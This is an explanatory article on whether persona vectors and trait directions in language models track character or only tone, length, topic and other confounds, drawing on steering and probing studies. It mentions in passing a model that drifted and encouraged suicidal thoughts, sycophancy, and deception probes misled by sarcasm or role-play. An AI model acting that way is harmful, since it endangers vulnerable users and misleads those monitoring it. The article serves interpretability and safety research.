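# Do trait directions in language models capture character or surface style?

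## What is a trait direction, and what would make it a direction for character?

A trait direction is a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that researchers have named after a character trait, such as altruism, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or a taste for risk. They find it by comparing the model's internal state while it writes text that shows the trait with its state while it writes text that does not. They can then use the direction to estimate how much of the trait is present in what the model is writing, or to strengthen or weaken the trait without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

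The technique comes from work on activation steering. Turner and colleagues introduced adding a vector to a model's internal state in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues scaled it up in 2024 with sets of contrasting examples. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published an automated method that starts from a plain description of a trait. Strictly, a "persona vector" is a direction produced by that method. "Trait direction" is the broader term for any direction named after a trait, however it was found.

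Text that shows a trait usually differs from text that does not in other ways too. It may be warmer, longer or about different things. A direction called "altruism" might therefore track a disposition to give things up for other people, or it might track the sound of altruistic prose. This matters when the direction is used as a safety check, because a measure of tone would miss a ruthless decision expressed in courteous language. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (ones anyone can download and inspect) with seven to twenty billion parameters, much smaller than the strongest commercial systems.

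### Activations, layers and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen 2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model used in many of these experiments, has 28 layers. Between layers, the model's state for each token is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Engineers call this list the residual stream because each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it.

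Suppose a model's activations had two numbers instead of several thousand, and averaged (4, 3) over a set of generous answers and (1, −1) over a set of selfish ones. Subtracting the selfish average from the generous one gives (3, 4), an arrow from the typical selfish answer to the typical generous one. This is called a difference in means, and most trait directions are of this kind.

Projection measures how far a new activation lies along the arrow. To calculate it, we multiply the matching numbers, add the products and divide by the arrow's length. The arrow (3, 4) has length 5 by Pythagoras, so the activation (2, 1) has a projection of (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 2. The activation (−2, 4) is quite different but also has a projection of 2. Because projection reduces the model's state to one number, two answers can have the same projection for unrelated reasons.

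Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. The vector (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 with (4, 3), 0 with the perpendicular vector (4, −3), and −1 with its opposite, (−3, −4). In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a modest cosine can be a sign that two directions are related. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors at successive points in the training of OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished model.

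Steering means adding a multiple of the arrow to the activations while the model writes. The rule that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use is

h → h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v/‖v‖ is the trait direction scaled to length one, μ is the typical size of an activation at that layer, and c is the dose. A c of 0.5 gives a push half as large as a typical activation. Too large a dose wrecks the text. At the extremes, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, saw answers whose stated reasoning did not match the final choice, and some that switched between English and Chinese. Since any push of sufficient size disturbs a model, careful experimenters also steer with a control direction, usually a random one of the same size, and count only the effect beyond it.

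### The persona-vector recipe

Building a trait direction starts with a sentence or two describing the trait. Sun and Zhang, who built an altruism vector in Qwen 2.5-7B, described altruistic responses as stressing benefits to other people, often while the speaker sacrifices or risks something and expects nothing in return.

A strong language model writes the rest of the materials from the description. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compares the original procedure with its own simplified version, lists these materials as five pairs of contrastive system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation begins. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. For risk-taking, Kocielnik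 and colleagues gave the model a "risk-seeking and bold" personality in one prompt and a "cautious and risk-averse" one in the other. The questions must give the model a chance to show the trait. For a vector named "evil", one question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that contains a lot of cash. Half of the forty questions are for building the vector, and the other half are kept for testing it.

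The target model then answers each question ten times under each prompt, because its answers vary from run to run. With twenty questions and five prompts on each side of the contrast, this gives a thousand answers per side.

Some of these answers are unusable because the model ignores the instruction, refuses it or produces nonsense. A second language model, the LLM judge, therefore scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and marking of short answers, uses a cut-off of 50 on both scales. Sun and Zhang keep answers that score below 50 for the trait on the opposite side of the contrast.

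Kocielnik and colleagues left out the filter, so their average included answers in which the model refused the persona ("As an AI, I don't have personal experiences"). Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, had the reverse problem with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It refused to produce examples when the word "evil" was in its system prompt, which left nothing to average. The judge sees only the text of an answer, so in practice the trait label covers whatever in that text earns a high score.

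For each answer that survives, the researchers record the activations at every layer and average them over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the tokens of the prompt. They average again over all the answers on one side, do the same for the other side, and subtract:

v = h⁺ − h⁻

Here h⁺ is the average for answers that show the trait and h⁻ the average for answers that show its opposite. The subtraction gives one vector per layer, and researchers pick a layer where steering works well, usually in the middle or later part of the network. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 of 28. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 20 most often worked best in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Because the average runs over every token of the answer, a greeting or an exclamation mark counts as much as the word that states a decision.

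Later groups use different numbers of questions and answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) builds its vectors from 400 answers by a three-billion-parameter model. Kocielnik and colleagues used twelve fixed questions and collected one answer to each under each prompt, for 120 answers in all. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put the same 240 questions to each of 275 roles, then repeated the procedure for 240 traits. Two vectors with the same name may therefore differ only because the researchers asked different questions.

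### Reading a trait and changing it

Projecting a model's activations onto a trait vector gives a single number that can be used to measure the trait. When Sun and Zhang instructed Qwen 2.5-7B to be altruistic, its answers projected further along the altruism vector, and an LLM judge scored the same answers as more altruistic. Instructions to be selfish produced about the same projections as no instructions. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not be the opposite direction from altruism. Lu and colleagues used projection to track a model over a whole conversation. As Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, its activations drifted away from the direction associated with its default assistant persona, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

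When the vector is used to steer the model, the judge scores the model's output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steer the model on twenty neutral questions that were not used to build the vector, generate ten continuations for each, and report the trait score with steering minus the score without it.

A direction that works as a probe may not work for steering, or vice versa. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, worked as probes, but their steering effects depended strongly on context. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built vectors for six occupations, such as mergers lawyer and law professor, in two models. The vectors were about equally stable in both models, but steering with them raised the share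 of answers that fully expressed the role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and by no more than 7.0 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues point out that earlier work treated a direction as valid if it predicted or steered the behaviour it was named for. That is a weak test when the judge assesses behaviour from text alone, because a vector for gentle phrasing would pass as a kindness vector with any judge that mistakes gentle phrasing for kindness.

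### Dispositions and manners

In psychology and philosophy, a trait is a tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, put this as a conditional: someone who has the attribute will, with some stated probability, act in manner Y in situation X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), the philosopher John Doris also requires that a trait show itself reliably, both over repeated occasions of the same kind and across widely different ones. A temperate person eats moderately at restaurants week after week, and is also moderate at home, at airports, with drink and when nobody is looking.

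Doris set this demanding standard to argue that most people do not meet it. He drew on experiments in which trivial circumstances seemed to decide whether people helped a stranger, and concluded that people typically have only "local" traits, which hold within a narrow range of situations. Critics dispute both the experiments and the conclusion. The idea that traits vary in breadth is still useful for language models. A direction might track generosity in the advice a model gives but have no bearing on how it divides money.

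Surface style is a text's tone, formality, length, formatting and vocabulary. It can differ from the disposition the text shows. Suppose a woman tells two models that her brother has lost his job and wants her spare room for a month. One model tenderly praises her for guarding her peace and suggests she tell him the room is taken. The other harshly tells her to stop dithering, clear the room and fetch him tonight. The first reply sounds warmer, but its advice is callous, so a reader judging by tone would rank the two replies in the opposite order from a reader judging by what happens to the brother. Kind advice usually comes in kind words, so a vector built from ordinary examples could represent either the kindness of the advice or the warmth of the wording.

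### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test as a measure of what it is named for, rather than of something else. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The two interpretations lead to different predictions, for instance about how students react when the threat is to their money. In the example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class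 or career aims. These results support the anxiety interpretation and rule out ambition.

Researchers have extracted statistical factors from language models' benchmark scores and interpreted them as capabilities. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that these factors were often proxies for model size instead.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two halves of Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning. A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with independent ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity when it does not agree too closely with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske insisted on both because every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren,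 classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of what the two sets of ratings had in common therefore came from the rating method.

Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts something the tester observes later. Cronbach and Meehl treat it as separate from construct validity, since an employer may care only whether a test with wooden blocks predicts good work. If the measure is named after a trait, though, its forecasts also become evidence about whether it measures that trait. They give more weight to successful predictions about outwardly different behaviours than to predictions about very similar ones.

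*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to directions inside a model. It adds a causal requirement that the model's ordinary behaviour depend on the direction, which is more than showing that steering along it changes behaviour. For a kindness direction, convergent evidence would be a high projection for kind replies, whether the wording is blunt or warm. Discriminant evidence would be a low projection for the tender reply that leaves the brother without a room. Predictive evidence would be a projection that predicts what the model does in a later task.

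Agreement between repeated runs of one extraction method is weaker evidence that a direction captures character. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each occupation's vector thirty times, and at ordinary levels of randomness the copies had cosine similarities above 0.9 with one another. Campbell and Fiske would call this reliability, meaning agreement between nearly identical methods, and a vector for tone could be just as reliable.

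### What each reading predicts

The clearest test is whether steering changes the model's choices. If a kindness direction tracks character, steering along it should change what the model does even when tone can't affect the outcome, such as how many dollars out of a hundred it gives to a stranger. If the direction tracks style, the amount should stay the same while the explanation becomes warmer. But a change in the amount isn't enough to show that the direction tracks character. Kocielnik and colleagues note that instructions to take risks in a particular task can also cue the model to choose larger quantities, and a vector that merely favoured large numbers would raise a donation too.

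The two readings differ most in what they predict when an answer is reworded. Someone can rewrite a kind answer as a curt list or in stiff legal prose without changing the advice. If the direction captures character, the projection should stay high, but if it captures style, the projection should fall, and it should rise for callous advice in soft words.

Testing a vector on new topics doesn't separate character from tone. A disposition should carry over from the moral dilemmas used to build the vector to a code review or a household budget, but a warm tone would carry over too, because it can go with any subject. Only the lack of any effect on choices would show that the vector captured tone. A change of topic does expose a vector that captures subject matter. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues guard against that by asking the same questions of every occupation, with 83% of them outside the occupation's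 own field.

A difference in means combines everything that separates the two sets of answers, so one vector can be part disposition and part style, in proportions that vary with the model and the method used to compute it.

### Traits in which style is part of the trait

The contrast between character and style does not apply straightforwardly to some traits, because those traits are themselves matters of tone or phrasing. A reply in rude words is not polite, even if the thought behind it is courteous. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define their "impolite" persona as responding in a rude or hostile tone and their "humorous" one as favouring playful or comic phrasing. They define "evil" and "sycophantic" by conduct, the first as harming or manipulating people and the second as agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.

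Researchers differ on which traits count as character and which as surface style. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits, ranging from loquacious and sarcastic to conscientious and ethical, and they class sycophancy, hallucination and hyperbole as "surface-stylistic". That seems wrong, at least for sycophancy, because a model that endorses a user's mistaken dose of medicine could harm the user, whatever its writing style.

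A person's manner can also be evidence of character. Gordon Allport, who helped to found the psychology of personality in the 1930s, defined a trait as something that guides both adaptive and expressive behaviour. In an inkblot test, as Bay Path University's *Allport* explains, what the patient says is one kind of evidence and the tone of voice is another. Allport thought that handwriting and gestures also reflect a stable individual style. Campbell and Fiske noted that whether something counts as trait or method depends on the tester's purpose. For example, a habit of saying yes to every item is the trait itself for a tester who wants to measure acquiescence, but noise for one who wants to measure something else.

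So we have to ask the question separately for each trait, starting with which features of the text are part of that trait by definition. Tone is part of politeness, but length and topic are not. No feature of the prose is part of altruism, because a gift of money can be generous without any words.

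## What else does a contrast between prompts pick up?

Researchers who subtract one set of answers from another usually assume that the two sets differ only in the trait. *SYNC* (2026), a method for steering a model with several personas, makes this assumption explicitly. It takes two answers to the same prompt, one that shows the persona and one that doesn't, and attributes the difference to the persona. Averaging over many such pairs then "cancels what is common to the pair and leaves the persona direction". What the two answers share does cancel, but whether only the persona remains depends on how the researchers produced the answers. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) point out that differences in topic, style, formatting or length can remain despite the pairing if they consistently go with one side.

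### What the subtraction keeps

Suppose the activation for one answer is a sum of separate contributions:

h = b + t·T + s·S + p·P + ε

Here b is whatever all the answers have in common. T, S and P are directions of length one for the trait, the surface style and the prompt template, which is the form of the instruction that produced the answer. The numbers t, s and p are the amounts of each in this answer, and ε is noise, meaning everything peculiar to it. Averaging each side and subtracting removes b and leaves

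v = Δt·T + Δs·S + Δp·P + Δε

where Δt is the average amount of the trait on one side minus the average amount on the other, and Δs, Δp and Δε are the same differences for style, template and noise. Trait and style enter on the same terms. If the altruistic answers are also warmer, warmth goes into the vector in proportion to how much warmer they are.

Asking more questions reduces the noise, along with the effect of anything else that varies independently of the contrast. Suppose warmth varied at random from answer to answer, with a standard deviation of 1. Two sets of 100 answers would then typically differ in average warmth by about 0.14, and two sets of 1,000 by about 0.045. But if the instructions for one side make its answers warmer by 2, that difference will remain however many answers are collected.

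The noise shrinks quickly as pairs are added. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared the vector from 500 pairs of activations with vectors from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. But the vector from all 500 pairs contains the same confounds as the vectors from the subsets.

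As an invented example, suppose T, S and P are perpendicular, there is no noise, and the two sides differ by 1 in the trait, 2 in style and 0.5 in the template. The vector's length is √(1² + 2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.29. Its cosine with the trait is 1/2.29 ≈ 0.44 and its cosine with style is 2/2.29 ≈ 0.87, so this "trait direction" is mostly a style direction. If the researchers rewrite their prompts so that the style difference falls to 0.2, the length drops to about 1.14 and the cosine with the trait rises to 0.88, even though the trait difference hasn't changed.

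We can apply both vectors to the two replies about the brother who needs a spare room. We score the harsh but kind reply +1 on the trait and −1 on warmth, and the tender but callous reply −1 and +1. The kind reply has a projection of −0.44 on the first vector and the callous reply has +0.44, so a monitor using that vector would rank them in the wrong order. On the second vector, their projections are +0.70 and −0.70.

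The sum is a simplification, because contributions don't always add up (sarcasm, for example, reverses the meaning of warm words) and the trait and style directions may not be perpendicular. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors for both ends of each Big Five dimension and found that "nervous" and "careless" pointed partly in the same direction. They suggest that the model learned this from text in which anxious people are also described as inattentive. When a trait direction and a style direction overlap like this, removing the style also removes some of the trait. With a cosine of 0.5 between them, the trait direction would lose about 13% of its length.

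### Tone and framing

The instructions often introduce differences in tone. To build a vector for apathy, *Persona Matters* told models to respond with "emotional detachment and minimal engagement". A model that follows this instruction will write coldly and probably briefly. But an adviser can be chatty and still apathetic, because apathy means not caring about someone's problem.

Prompt pairs can differ in even more ways. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts formality by pairing a request for a professional email summarising quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about the quarter. These differ in genre and audience as well as formality. Its truthfulness pair sets a request for an accurate summary of an event against a request for made-up details about it, so the prompts also differ in task.

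Such differences can matter a lot, because models respond strongly to some style directions. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared many stylistic features in two models. Six were among the ten most effective to steer in both models: bullet points, step-by-step explanation, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and emphasis in capitals. Other styles, such as rhyme and screenplay format, were consistently among the least effective. The experiment didn't measure how much of a trait vector these features make up, but it shows that tone and formatting have their own usable directions, which a careless contrast could pick up.

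Framing causes similar trouble for detectors of deception. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of human-like misconduct in models, tested existing deception probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, on answers that contained falsehoods but no intent to deceive. In these answers, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", speaking as a medieval peasant, rehearsing an actor's line or translating someone else's lie. The probes often flagged the answers as deceptive. Their training examples evidently didn't separate lying from saying false things, so the probes learned cues that the two have in common.

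### Length and formatting

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that models given a persona wrote systematically longer answers than they did to the same tasks without one. The increase was largest for Qwen models, which many trait-direction experiments use.

The same study argues that length is better treated as a mediator, a step between cause and effect, than as a confound, because the persona causes the extra length. Length explained almost none of the persona's effect on instruction-following. Across about 33,000 observations, the odds of meeting a constraint with a persona were 0.124 times the odds without one, and 0.127 times after adjusting for the length of the first answer.

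If an instruction to be altruistic makes the model write twice as much, the altruism vector will contain whatever distinguishes long answers from short ones. Whether length is a mediator or a confound, the researcher naming the vector still has to decide whether that difference is part of altruism.

Averaging over tokens stops a long answer from contributing a larger total, but length still affects what the average contains. In a four-word refusal, most of the average comes from the refusal itself, while in a 300-word refusal most of it comes from apologies, reasons, headings and closing offers of help.

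A single adjective in a prompt can change several features of the answers at once. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that asking for either "concise" or "efficient" answers shortened them and lowered their ratings on social qualities. Asking for an "expert" raised ratings of efficiency but lowered ratings of conciseness. A vector for efficiency built from "efficient" answers would therefore probably include some brevity and coldness, while one built from "expert" answers might include neither.

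Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how much of a character-trait direction is length or formatting. Measuring this would be fairly simple. For length, a researcher could build a direction from long and short answers that show the trait equally, then calculate its cosine with the trait vector. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) has the nearest result. It reports that a conciseness vector was close to perpendicular to vectors for output language and for jailbreaking (getting a model past its safety training), but warns that sequence length may account for part of any overlap. Neither output language nor jailbreaking is a character trait, so the question remains open for traits such as altruism and sycophancy.

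### Topic

A direction can also pick up the subject matter of its examples. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives a simple case from image generation. If most of the examples of old people are old men, the age direction also changes gender.

Xenos and colleagues tested this in language models by deliberately skewing the topics in their data. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as words related to fishing, and sorted the examples into five topic groups. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. They built steering directions from each dataset and scored the steered text from 0 to 2, combining how clearly it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and whether it still addressed the user's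 request.

One of the methods, grand-mean centring, subtracts the average of all the concepts from the average of the target concept, which is close to an ordinary difference in means. It scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed mix, a fall of 46%. With the skewed mix, its direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic, so about 72% of the vector's squared length lay along the topic. Its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the topic could therefore be at most 0.53.

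Methods that removed the topic lost much less of their score on the skewed data. When the researchers subtracted the component for the topic they had planted, the score was 0.583. Their own method, contrastive covariance steering, doesn't need to know the topic. It looks for directions along which examples of the target concept stand out and examples of other concepts don't, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of its score on balanced data, and its direction had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic.

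The experiment shows that a skewed dataset can badly damage a direction, but the skew was extreme and the concepts were not character traits. The remedy also removes only variation that the target shares with other concepts in the pool. If altruism were the only trait in the pool that came with a warm tone, warmth would look specific to altruism and could remain in its direction.

The same method did improve steering for the Big Five. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average score for expressing the intended trait rose from 75.2 with the plain difference in means to 83.1 with the new method. But an LLM judge assigned these scores by rating how intensely the text expressed the trait, so they don't show whether the improved vectors contain less style.

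Xenos and colleagues also translated each direction into the model's vocabulary to see which words ranked highest. For a concept about programming with dates in Qwen3-8B, the top three words for the plain difference in means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the top three for their method were fragments of code for handling dates. This check takes little compute and can show that a vector has picked up the wrong subject, but it doesn't measure what steering does.

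### The prompt template

The persona-vector recipe leaves prompt tokens out of the average, but the activations for the answer still reflect the prompt because the model attends to its instructions as it generates each token. Some of the difference between the two sides of a contrast may therefore come from the content and wording of the instructions, separately from any trait.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, subtracted a neutral prompt from prompts that gave a model a favourite animal or an emotion. The resulting differences had cosines of 0.56 to 0.96 with those for other traits. A vector built against a neutral prompt can therefore largely reflect that the model was given a trait, whichever trait it was.

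This is less of a problem for Chen and Arditi's method, because it puts an instruction on both sides of the contrast. The shared effect of being told to adopt a manner should mostly cancel, and using five differently worded pairs should average out the quirks of any one wording. But consistent differences in phrasing don't cancel, for instance if the instructions against a trait are usually prohibitions ("don't", "avoid") and the instructions for it are not.

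### Answer labels

When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, the contrast can pick up the answer itself. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a clear case in a logic task where the model reads a statement and decides whether a second one follows from it or contradicts it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

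Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted its average activation on failures from its average on successes, hoping to find a direction that would correct its reasoning. But the successes were almost all entailments and the failures almost all contradictions, so the vector largely captured the difference between the two labels.

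Steering the model only on the kinds of problem it had been getting wrong raised accuracy to 100%. When the researchers applied the same vector to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called 298 of 500 valid inferences contradictions.

Other checks supported the same explanation. Steering only while the model wrote out its reasoning fixed nothing, but steering only at the final label fixed everything. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the desired label's score gave the same accuracy as steering with the vector.

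Vectors for character traits could have this problem too. If most of the altruistic answers begin with "Yes" and most of the selfish ones with "No", the vector might partly represent agreement. The risk is smaller when answers are long, since one word hardly affects the average, and larger when researchers build a vector from multiple-choice or yes-or-no answers. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels on both sides, subtracting the label direction, or swapping the labels in half of the examples. Kocielnik and colleagues removed shortcut directions from their risk-taking vectors.

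### A different formula for the same examples

The confound is in the examples, so changing the formula that turns them into a vector usually doesn't help. Yuan and Vlachos also tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most, and accuracy on the problems the model already solved still fell to 44.2%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the difference in means with logistic regression, which learns the boundary that best separates the two sides. The two vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen.

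Agreement of this kind, which is sometimes presented as a sign that a direction is real, shows only that the direction isn't an accident of one formula. A classifier will use tone to separate kind answers from callous ones if tone separates them, so the two methods can agree on a vector that is mostly tone. Contrastive covariance steering did better in the topic experiment because it also used information about how the examples of other concepts vary.

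### How a judge can add style

The LLM judge that filters answers in the persona-vector recipe reads only their text, so an answer that announces the trait is more likely to pass than one that only acts on it. If a neighbour asks to borrow a car, a model might write "Take it, I'll get the bus," or it might write a paragraph about how much it values helping others without saying whether the neighbour can have the car. A judge could easily give the second answer the higher score for altruism.

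Suppose, for example, that trait and style vary independently among the answers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's score is their sum. If the filter keeps the highest-scoring half of the answers on the trait side and the lowest-scoring half on the opposite side, average style rises by 0.56 on the trait side and falls by 0.56 on the other. This creates a style difference of 1.13 that the prompts did not produce. The trait difference also grows by 1.13, so filtering may still be worthwhile, even though it selects for style as well as the trait.

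Some evidence suggests that judges' scores follow surface features. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that longer answers tended to receive higher sycophancy scores. The correlation was weak overall (0.178 across 1,200 answers) but reached 0.548 for prompts in which the user claimed authority. The audit can't determine whether the judges rewarded length or whether longer answers contained more flattery, since praise takes words. In one category, where users sought validation for their egos, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.163) because the most sycophantic answers were short and gushing. A judge biased only by length would have produced a positive correlation there too.

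The same preference for visible traits can affect which traits get a vector. When Lu and colleagues built their 240 trait vectors, they kept a trait only if at least ten of its prompt pairs produced answers whose scores differed by 50 points or more. Zeng and colleagues classified traits by how the model's responses changed as they increased the steering dose. These are sensible ways to avoid useless vectors, but a trait like keeping promises, which shows over weeks and not in one reply, could fail such a test even if the model had it.

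### No outside criterion

A more basic problem is that the trait is often defined only by the prompts. The instructions, the scoring guide and the test questions all come from one written description. If that description mixes character with style, every later step will mix them too, and a direction that captures the mixture will pass the tests.

*Neural Transparency* illustrates the problem. To check its vectors, the researchers had Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, write system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, with five prompts per level. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the projection for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination.

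These results show that a vector can track how strongly a prompt asks for a trait, but not that it tracks anything beyond the prompt, because prompts define the trait in both the construction and the test. The result may be weaker for hallucination than for funniness and formality because those two are easy to recognize from the wording, while hallucination depends on whether a statement is true, which the wording may not reveal. Other possible explanations are that the three-billion-parameter model represents hallucination poorly or that Haiku's five levels were uneven.

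### Does it matter who writes the prompts?

If vectors depended on the quirks of the model that wrote the contrastive prompts, replacing that model should make them much less effective. To test this, Feng and colleagues had four models write the prompts, built Big Five vectors from each set, and used the vectors to steer Llama-3-8B on PersonalityBench, a benchmark with about ninety situational questions per trait.

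| Model that wrote the prompts | PersonalityBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |

All four sets of vectors worked, and even the set from the smallest writer model beat a simple one-adjective prompt, which scored 8.39. This is evidence against the idea that a vector is an artefact of one model's phrasing. A habit of Claude's, such as a favourite opening phrase, can't explain most of the effect.

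The differences aren't trivial, though. Claude's prompts beat the simple prompt by 1.21 points, while the smallest model's prompts beat it by only 0.54, less than half as much.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't rule out a confound that every writer would introduce. All four models worked from the same trait descriptions, some of which mention style. The outgoing pole is "talkative", and the self-interested pole includes "straightforward communication", so any writer would produce prompts for chattiness and bluntness. The four models also learned from broadly similar text, in which kind people speak warmly, so they would probably add warmth to "compassionate" even if the description left it out. The results are benchmark scores for written answers, so they don't show whether the four sets of vectors point in the same direction.

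Feng and colleagues also checked their judge by having models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same steered answers. The scores agreed closely; for one trait at the highest steering strength, they were 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8 out of 100. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one company's judge, but all three models scored the same text and could all have mistaken a style for a trait in the same way.

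### Matching the two sides

The most direct way to prevent a confound is to keep it the same on both sides, which in the formula means setting Δs to zero before subtracting. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this with pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". It fills the same template with a hundred different subjects. The two sentences in each pair have the same length, grammar and topic, so these can't enter the vector.

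Researchers could do something similar for personality. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, built each Big Five direction from 200 pairs that contrasted a high level of the trait with a low one. If the two halves of every pair also had the same length, topic and syntax, none of those features could enter the vector. Where exact matching isn't practical, researchers can discard the worst mismatches. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* kept only pairs in which one answer was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the other. To leave out greetings and sign-offs, researchers can also average over only the tokens that carry the concept, as the image-steering study on age and gender did.

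Matching prompts has drawbacks. A vector computed from "I gave it away" and "I kept it" avoids differences in tone, but it may capture the verbs "give" and "keep" more than generosity. A sentence about a happy chef describes someone else's mood, and a model's representation of other people's moods may not drive its own answers. Long, natural answers are closer to the behaviour that researchers care about, but they are much harder to match.

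Researchers can keep natural answers and still cancel out tone by deliberately mixing it. For kindness, they could collect equal numbers of kind and callous answers, with half of each in warm words and half in harsh words. Warm and harsh wording would then each be equally common on both sides of the contrast. Callous answers in warm words would be the hardest to obtain, because a model told to be callous usually drops the warmth too, and a judge might score them as kind and discard them. Balancing also works only for features that someone thought to balance. Xenos and colleagues warn that hidden imbalances can remain even in an explicitly balanced dataset.

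## How much of what steering changes is tone and wording?

To see how a vector changes a model's writing in practice, researchers can compare the model's steered and unsteered answers to the same question and look for differences unrelated to the target trait. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models with eight or nine billion parameters each.

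### Fifteen dimensions of style

The researchers took eleven behaviours from a collection of questions that a language model had written, 8,284 questions in all. Some of the behaviours are traits, such as conscientiousness or a preference for immediate rewards. Others are opinions, such as support for average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise average well-being. Each question comes with two opposing answers, for example $10 today or $100 in a month. To build a vector, the researchers had the model read every question with each answer, then took the difference between the average final-token activations for the two sets of answers. The persona-vector recipe has the model write long answers in character, but this method doesn't. The model then answered the questions at eight steering strengths, four toward the behaviour and four away from it.

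The researchers showed an LLM judge 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and asked how the two differed. The judge produced 1,028 descriptions, which a person merged into 26 dimensions, such as formality, reasoning depth and use of metaphor. The judge then scored every answer on each dimension from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). A person also scored 120 of the pairs, and the researchers kept the fifteen dimensions on which the person and the judge agreed well enough about which answer had more of the feature. For twelve of these, agreement averaged only 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other three (ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor) were too rare for that statistic, but agreement on them reached 0.90 on a statistic suited to rare features.

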